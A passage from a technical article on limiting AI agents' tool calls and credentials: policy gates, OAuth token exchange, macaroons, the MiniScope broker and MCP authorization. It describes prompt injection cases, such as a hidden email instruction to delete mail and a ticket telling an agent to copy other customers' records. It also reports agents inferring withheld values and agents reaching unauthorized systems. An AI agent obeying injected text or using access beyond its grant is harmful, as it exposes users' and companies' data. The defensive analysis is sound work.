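A gate enforces only the rules it has. Shivakumar and colleagues ran their attacks before they had written the rule that a message's text must come from the function that removes private fields. When they replayed the recorded calls, the original policy allowed five that their hand-written guard would have refused. Adding the rule made the policy refuse all five, but the researchers first had to notice that it was missing.

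Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces different mistakes. In most of Progent's failures on ASB, the model allowed the attacker's tool because its name and description closely resembled those of the legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think a person would have struggled to tell them apart too. A model that writes the rules before the agent reads anything is fairly safe from prompt injection, but one that revises them later has to read what the tools returned, which may contain injected instructions.

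Trusted tools can also return hostile content. If an attacker changes Acme Paper's account number in the supplier directory, Agenra will follow its policy correctly and pay the attacker. An attacker may not need the agent to take a forbidden action. If Dana asks for a good hotel in Leeds, a dishonest review can steer the agent towards one of several hotels it is allowed to book. Shi and colleagues leave such attacks out of Progent's scope and removed two of them from their AgentDojo tests.

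### The cost in usefulness

Millstone and colleagues measured the downsides of a strict gate that checks calls and also removes protected records and fields from the results before the agent sees them. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing work requests. They work at Redpanda, a data company that runs its own version of their gate in production.

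In the main comparison, the gate cut the share of trials with a forbidden disclosure or action from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also cut the share in which the agent did what the user had asked, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But some of the work done without the gate had broken the rules. The share of trials in which the work was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points with the gate.

The figure that matters depends on the agent's job. A company that handles medical records should care about work that is both safe and useful, and it would gain a great deal from the gate. Someone whose agent sorts public bug reports would mostly notice the tasks the agent no longer finishes.

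The gate also didn't stop every leak. In four trials, the agent used other information to work out a protected value that the gate had withheld, then included it in its answer. In another, the agent learned something from the number of records the gate had removed.

### Effects that never reach the gate

Everything so far assumes that the agent can act only through the gate, which is often false for coding agents because they usually have a tool that runs any command on the computer. The gate checks one call, such as "run tidy.py", but the program may read files, open network connections and use any credential it finds. A rule based on the command's text is unreliable because the text may not show what the program will do.

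Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its MCP servers without any changes to the agent, but then it can't check the agent's built-in tools. Installing Progent inside the agent lets it check those tools too, but requires changing the agent's code.

In 2026, agents run by AI laboratories reached external systems that nobody had authorized them to use. A gate for tool calls can't prevent this if the agent has another route to the network.

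The operating system and the network therefore have to block the other routes. An engineer can run the agent under a separate account that can't read the user's files, and let the agent's computer connect only to the gate. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that apply limits at this level. AgentBound confines the processes of MCP servers, and ceLLMate intercepts web requests from an agent's browser.

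These limits are too coarse to replace the gate. A firewall that allows connections to the bank can't block a payment to Birch Ltd while allowing one to Acme Paper. But without these limits, the gate fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check. To test the limits, an engineer can run a program under the agent's account and confirm that it can't connect to the bank without going through the gate.

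## Giving an AI agent credentials that fit the task

A gate checks what an agent proposes to do, but the service that receives the request can usually check only the credential. If the agent gets around the gate, or the gate has a bad rule, the credential's scope is the next limit on the damage. PocketOS's agent had no such limit, because the token it found covered the company's whole hosting account.

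Companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Companies can't rely on the agent to use only the weaker ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

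Suppose Dana's company runs a help desk where its customers report problems, and she asks an agent to summarize customer 17's open tickets. The agent only needs to read those tickets.

### Three ways to log an agent in

| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What the help desk's log shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It uses Dana's login | Everything Dana can do | Dana read ticket 501 |
| It uses a service account that serves all the staff | Everything the account can do, whoever is asking | support-bot read ticket 501 |
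| It has its own identity and acts for Dana | What the company allows the agent and Dana has delegated to it | ticket-agent read ticket 501 for Dana |

Letting the agent use Dana's login takes the least work, and the help desk's existing rules for Dana still apply. But if 40 tickets are closed overnight, the log doesn't show whether Dana or her agent closed them. Cutting off the agent may also log Dana out.

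A shared service account separates the agent from Dana, but requests to the help desk no longer identify the person who asked. The account needs enough access for everyone's tasks, so a clerk who is allowed to see only customer 17 could ask the agent about customer 18 and get an answer, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The company could keep its own record of who asked the agent for what and match it to the help desk's log by time, but matching becomes guesswork when two people use the agent at once.

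The third arrangement is the best of the three, but a new account name alone is not enough. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and narrow roles may reach data it was not meant to have. If ticket-agent can always read every ticket and never tells the help desk whom it is working for, it is still a shared service account.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They find few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. A log that names both Dana and the agent helps with traceability, but it doesn't show whether the agent read ticket 501 because Dana asked or because of a prompt injection.

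### The overlap of three sets of rights

Let U be the user's rights, A the rights that the company allows the agent, and G the task grant, which is the part of her authority that the user delegates for this task. The agent's effective rights should be the intersection of the three, meaning the rights that appear in every set:

effective rights = U ∩ A ∩ G

Suppose that Dana looks after customers 17 and 18, that the agent may only read, and that a language model drafted the task grant and made it too broad:

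U = {read 17, read 18, close 17, close 18}

A = {read 17, read 18, read 19}

G = {read 17, read 19, close 17}

Only "read 17" is in all three. Leaving out any one of the sets lets something else through:

| Sets the system checks | Effective rights | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and G | read 17, read 19 | Dana sees a customer she has no right to see |
| U and G | read 17, close 17 | An agent that should only read can close tickets |
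| U and A | read 17, read 18 | The agent can read tickets the task doesn't need |
| U, A and G | read 17 | Nothing |

The help desk should work this out at each request, because Dana's rights may have changed since the agent got its token.

The rule is sometimes too strict. The compiler in Hardy's 1988 paper had to update a statistics file that its users had no right to change, so limiting it to rights its users also had would have blocked the update. An agent might similarly need to tell Dana the average waiting time for all customers, although she isn't allowed to read most of their tickets. The safest solution is probably a separate function that returns only the average and has its own permission to read the tickets. The agent then needs only the right to call that function.

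An intersection also can't express that two rights, such as reading private tickets and posting on a public page, are dangerous together. Noyan's design therefore combines a limit on each role's rights, a judgment about the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations.

### What four standards add to one token

The ordinary OAuth token that Drift used could carry a scope such as "tickets:read", but that scope would cover every customer's tickets. Four later internet standards, published as RFCs, let a token describe Dana's task more precisely.

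| Standard | What it adds | For Dana's task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | A way to trade one token for another that records who is acting for whom | ticket-agent acts for Dana |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | The service where the client will use the token | The help desk |
| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Structured details in place of a short scope name | Read the open tickets of customer 17 |
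| Proof of possession (RFC 9449) | A link between the token and a secret key | Only the software that holds ticket-agent's key can use the token |

The agent starts by sending the authorization server two tokens, one representing Dana and one representing itself. Its request also names the help desk, describes the access it wants and proves that it holds a particular key. If the server agrees, it issues a token with contents roughly like these:

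```
subject:   Dana
actor:     ticket-agent
audience:  help desk
details:   read tickets where customer = 17 and status = open
key:       fingerprint of ticket-agent's public key
expires:   in five minutes
```

The help desk can then compare each request with the token:

| Request | Decision | Part of the token that settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read an open ticket of customer 17 | Allow | All parts match |
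| Read a ticket of customer 18 | Deny | Details |
| Close a ticket of customer 17 | Deny | Details |
| Use the token at the billing service | Deny | Audience |
| Use a copy of the token without the key | Deny | Key |

To meet the last condition, the agent uses its secret key to sign a short statement for each request. The statement includes the operation, the address and the time, so a thief can't attach it to a different request. This is a more exact version of the address check that protected Okta's data. Signing doesn't help if the thief copies the key along with the token, so the key should be stored where the agent's other software can't read it.

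*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes the delegation in this example from impersonation, in which the new token would identify only Dana. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, but the help desk's log would not show which actions were the agent's, just as if the agent had used her login.

The standards let a token carry these limits, but software still has to set and enforce them. The authorization server has to apply the company's rules about Dana and the agent when it decides whether to issue the token. The help desk has to interpret "customer = 17" and look up which customer each ticket belongs to. If it checks only that the token is genuine, the limits have no effect.

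In token exchange, a client that asks for several scopes at several services is asking for every scope at every service. An agent that wants to read at the help desk and delete at an archive would therefore be asking for four permissions when it needs two, so it should request two separate tokens. The new token also isn't tied to the old one, so the agent's token may keep working after Dana's original token is revoked. A short lifetime limits how long that can last, and one example token in the standard expires after a minute.

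### When one agent hires another

Agents often give part of their work to other agents. If ticket-agent asks summary-agent to write the summary, another exchange can produce a token that names summary-agent as the current actor and records ticket-agent inside as the previous one. But Jones and colleagues forbid services from using previous actors in access decisions. The chain is useful to an investigator, but a service can't use it to enforce a rule such as "refuse anything that came through ticket-agent".

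Two proposals are meant to make these records more dependable. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. His draft separates the registered application, the person who authorized the work and the agent doing it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges. Both documents are drafts by individuals, so they may change a great deal or never become standards.

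The chain also needs to lose permissions as it grows, or at least never gain any. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a property of any well-formed system. With token exchange, the authorization server has to enforce it at each exchange. With macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, any holder can narrow the token's permissions without contacting a server.

### Macaroons: a token that can only get narrower

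A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. Adding a restriction produces a new signature, which is a keyed hash (HMAC) of that restriction. A keyed hash turns a text and a secret key into a short code. Anyone with the key can easily compute the code, but someone with only the text and the code can't work out the key.

The macaroon uses each signature as the key for the next:

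sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

K is a secret that only the help desk has. Here are two steps for Dana's task:

```
sig0 = HMAC(K, "task 881 for Dana")

STEP 1: the help desk limits the token to one customer
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "customer = 17")
it gives ticket-agent the identifier, this restriction and sig1

STEP 2: ticket-agent limits the token to reading
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "action = read")
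it gives summary-agent the identifier, both restrictions and sig2
```

When summary-agent presents its token, the help desk repeats the calculation, starting from K. It accepts the token only if the result matches sig2 and the request satisfies both restrictions.

Suppose a prompt injection makes summary-agent try to widen its token. It can't remove "action = read" because that requires sig1, which it can't calculate from sig2. If it changes "customer = 17" to "customer = 18", the signature the help desk calculates won't match the token's. It can add "customer = 18" as a third restriction and sign it correctly, but the token then permits nothing, because no ticket belongs to both customers.

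This guarantee covers only the token that summary-agent received. Ticket-agent still has sig1, and if both agents run on the same computer, summary-agent may be able to read it. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it within its restrictions. Every service that checks the token needs K, which makes the basic design awkward when different companies run the services.

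Somebody must also choose sensible restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that uses macaroons for agents and selects scopes by comparing their meaning with the task. The hash prevents anyone from widening the scope later, but it doesn't correct a bad first choice. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a design for coding agents. The software around the agent sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the model sees any text from the repository. When an agent delegates work, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get within that ceiling.

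### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a separate program that stores credentials for an agent, checks each request the agent makes and adds the right credential before forwarding the request to the service. The agent never receives the credentials, so it can't leak them. If it bypasses the broker, its request reaches the service without a credential.

Zhou and Zhang describe a strict version called SUDP. The user approves a standardized description of one operation, and the program that holds the credential carries out only the operation described.

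Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a broker that also works out which permissions a task needs. It works with ordinary services such as Gmail and Slack:

1. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make.
2. MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan.
3. If the set includes anything new, it asks the user, who can allow it always, for this session or once, or can refuse.
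4. MiniScope gives the agent a session token.
5. The agent sends its calls with this token. MiniScope checks each one and replaces the token with the user's real credential.

In one example, Alice asks an agent to reply to an email, and MiniScope asks her for permission to read her email. The email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to ask Alice for full access to her mailbox. She can see that replying doesn't require that much access and refuse.

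For the second step, MiniScope uses the scopes that each service already publishes. Let xₛ be 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let the cost of a scope be the number of API methods it permits. MiniScope solves this problem:

minimize Σ cost(s) · xₛ

such that every call in the plan falls under at least one selected scope.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than necessary. Suppose a plan has to read a ticket and look up a customer. One scope covers four methods for tickets, another covers three other methods for customers, and a third covers five methods, including both that the plan needs. Choosing separately permits seven methods, while the third scope alone permits five. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods come under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so choices between overlapping scopes are common.

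Language models were much worse than the solver at choosing minimal permissions. Zhu and colleagues tested five models on requests they had generated for ten real applications. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and the open-source models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, not counting the time people take to answer its prompts.

They also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with what their advertised features needed. Six asked for too much:

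| Connector | Methods it could use | Methods under MiniScope's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but it could change and delete messages. The extra scope in Claude's file connector was optional. These results date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the permissions since.

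Counting the methods a scope permits has the same weakness as counting Railway's excess permissions, because reading a calendar counts as much as deleting one. MiniScope also ranks Google's scope for reading events on public calendars as more sensitive than the general scope for reading events, because the public one permits more methods. For a task that either scope would cover, the solver would therefore choose the general one, which also exposes private events.

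A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Two sets can both be enough for the task while each contains a permission the other lacks. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose between such sets and doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. A person may have a strong preference between exposing a calendar and exposing an address book, even if the two scopes permit the same number of methods.

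A broker also gathers many credentials in one place, as Drift did. MiniScope's store holds the user's real credentials, and the services don't enforce its narrower limits, so an attacker who took over the broker would get everything those credentials allow. A broker would be safer if it requested narrow, short-lived tokens from services that offer them.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

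Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect many credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version of 28 July, makes authorization optional. A server that supports authorization and is accessed over the web should follow the specification. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates directly with the agent should instead take credentials from its environment, where the agent may also read them, as in NordLayer's case.

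A client must use resource indicators to name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for anyone else. The specification doesn't list the other three standards from Dana's example, and its clients send ordinary bearer tokens.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids an MCP server to pass the client's token on to another service. Suppose ticket-agent connects to an MCP server that gets its data from the help desk:

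```
FORBIDDEN: the server forwards the agent's token

handleCall(request):
    send request to the help desk with request.token

REQUIRED: the server checks the token, then uses a separate one

handleCall(request):
    if request.token was not issued for this server, refuse
    upstreamToken = the token that the help desk's issuer gave this server
    send request to the help desk with upstreamToken
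```

Forwarding works only if the help desk accepts a token meant for the MCP server. If services accept each other's tokens, an attacker who controls one service can use the tokens it receives to access the others.

A separate token prevents this but doesn't guarantee narrow access. If the MCP server uses one powerful upstream token for everybody, the server is again acting as a shared service account and must check for itself what Dana may see. Token exchange would be a natural way to get an upstream token limited to Dana's task.

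The protocol's advice on scopes has a similar gap. A client should start with the scopes it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a call. Each new request should also include the scopes the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose them. If Dana's agent reads tickets on Monday, edits a file on Tuesday and sends a message on Wednesday, it may end the week with a token for all three. This saves Dana from repeated login screens, but the agent keeps access from earlier tasks that its current task may not need.

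*CreepScope* (2026), a study of the access that agents keep after using it, treats checking each call and removing access after the work as separate properties. An agent can pass every check and still hold access it no longer needs.

### How servers apply the rules

The largest count comes from a team based mainly at Fudan University. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet:

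| How clients log in | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first figure somewhat overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let any visitor query more than 5,000 records.

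The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. These 119 don't represent all OAuth servers, because the team could test only those that let new clients register automatically. It also had to leave out 316 whose owners had strict access controls, and these may well have been better protected. Automatic registration was the most common source of flaws, affecting 96.6% of the servers tested. The July specification keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

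Passing tokens through isn't one of the study's nine types of flaw, so the study doesn't show how many servers follow that rule. The rule matters for many of them, since 81 of the 119 servers connected users to another service.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports worse results from a smaller sample. Of the 414 running servers it examined, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. In a wider group of 640, it found 687 tools that offered command execution on the server's computer without a login.

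### Official guidance and vendors' surveys

The US National Security Agency published an information sheet on MCP in May 2026. The software company IntuitionLabs quotes the agency's criticism that the protocol doesn't support exchanging information about role-based access. A server therefore can't learn Dana's role through the protocol, and presumably has to look it up elsewhere to work out the U in the intersection. NIST, the American standards agency, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. It asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and set no requirements.

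Most figures on the long-lived credentials that agents depend on come from companies that sell products to manage them. Astrix's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025) reports that 88% of the open-source MCP servers it examined require credentials. Astrix used a language model to classify the servers and concedes that this yes-or-no result is probably inaccurate. According to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*, the sample was 5,200 servers, and 53% relied on fixed secrets such as API keys. The university study's 29% isn't directly comparable because it covers live servers, whereas Astrix examined published code, including programs that nobody may be running, and its figure probably includes the keys that servers use to reach other services.

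Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that administrators can use an API key to connect three in four plug-ins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff. The key is long-lived and usually belongs to a user or service account, so an assistant connected this way works under one of the two weaker arrangements. The figure counts plug-ins that allow an API key, and some administrators may choose a safer method.

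None of these figures measures how much access agents keep but no longer use. A company can estimate this by listing each agent's permissions and checking when the agent last used each one.

### The costs of narrow credentials

The most common obstacle is that services don't offer scopes narrow enough for the task. Slack's permission to send messages typically covers everyone in the workspace, so no choice of scope can limit an agent to one colleague. A broker can add the limit by checking the recipient's name in each call, but it must then interpret every tool's arguments. Zhu and colleagues left such checks out of MiniScope by default because they feared that detailed questions would overwhelm users.

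A system that asks users to approve fairly broad permissions still has to ask often. Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with several kinds of simulated user on three months of Gmail requests invented by a language model. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. A simulated user with security-minded instructions had to answer four times as often when the system asked about each method separately. The simulation doesn't measure how soon real users would start choosing "Always allow" without reading.

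Companies can avoid many of these questions by preparing grants for common tasks. If Dana's team summarizes tickets every day, an administrator can define a grant that covers one customer's open tickets for ten minutes, and the software can fill in the customer from the page Dana is viewing. She would then need to approve only unusual requests. An administrator has to define a grant for each kind of task, so this approach suits a help desk much better than a general-purpose assistant.

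A token can also fit the task exactly and still permit harm. Ticket-agent could misread a complaint, or use another tool to copy private notes about customer 17 into a public page. MiniScope isn't designed to stop misuse within a permission that the user has granted, so preventing it requires rules about tool arguments and data flow.

The narrow token still makes some attacks hardly worth attempting. Suppose customer 17 hides instructions in a ticket telling the agent to copy other customers' tickets into its reply. An agent using a shared service account might do it, but with the token in Dana's example it can read only the open tickets that customer 17 wrote.
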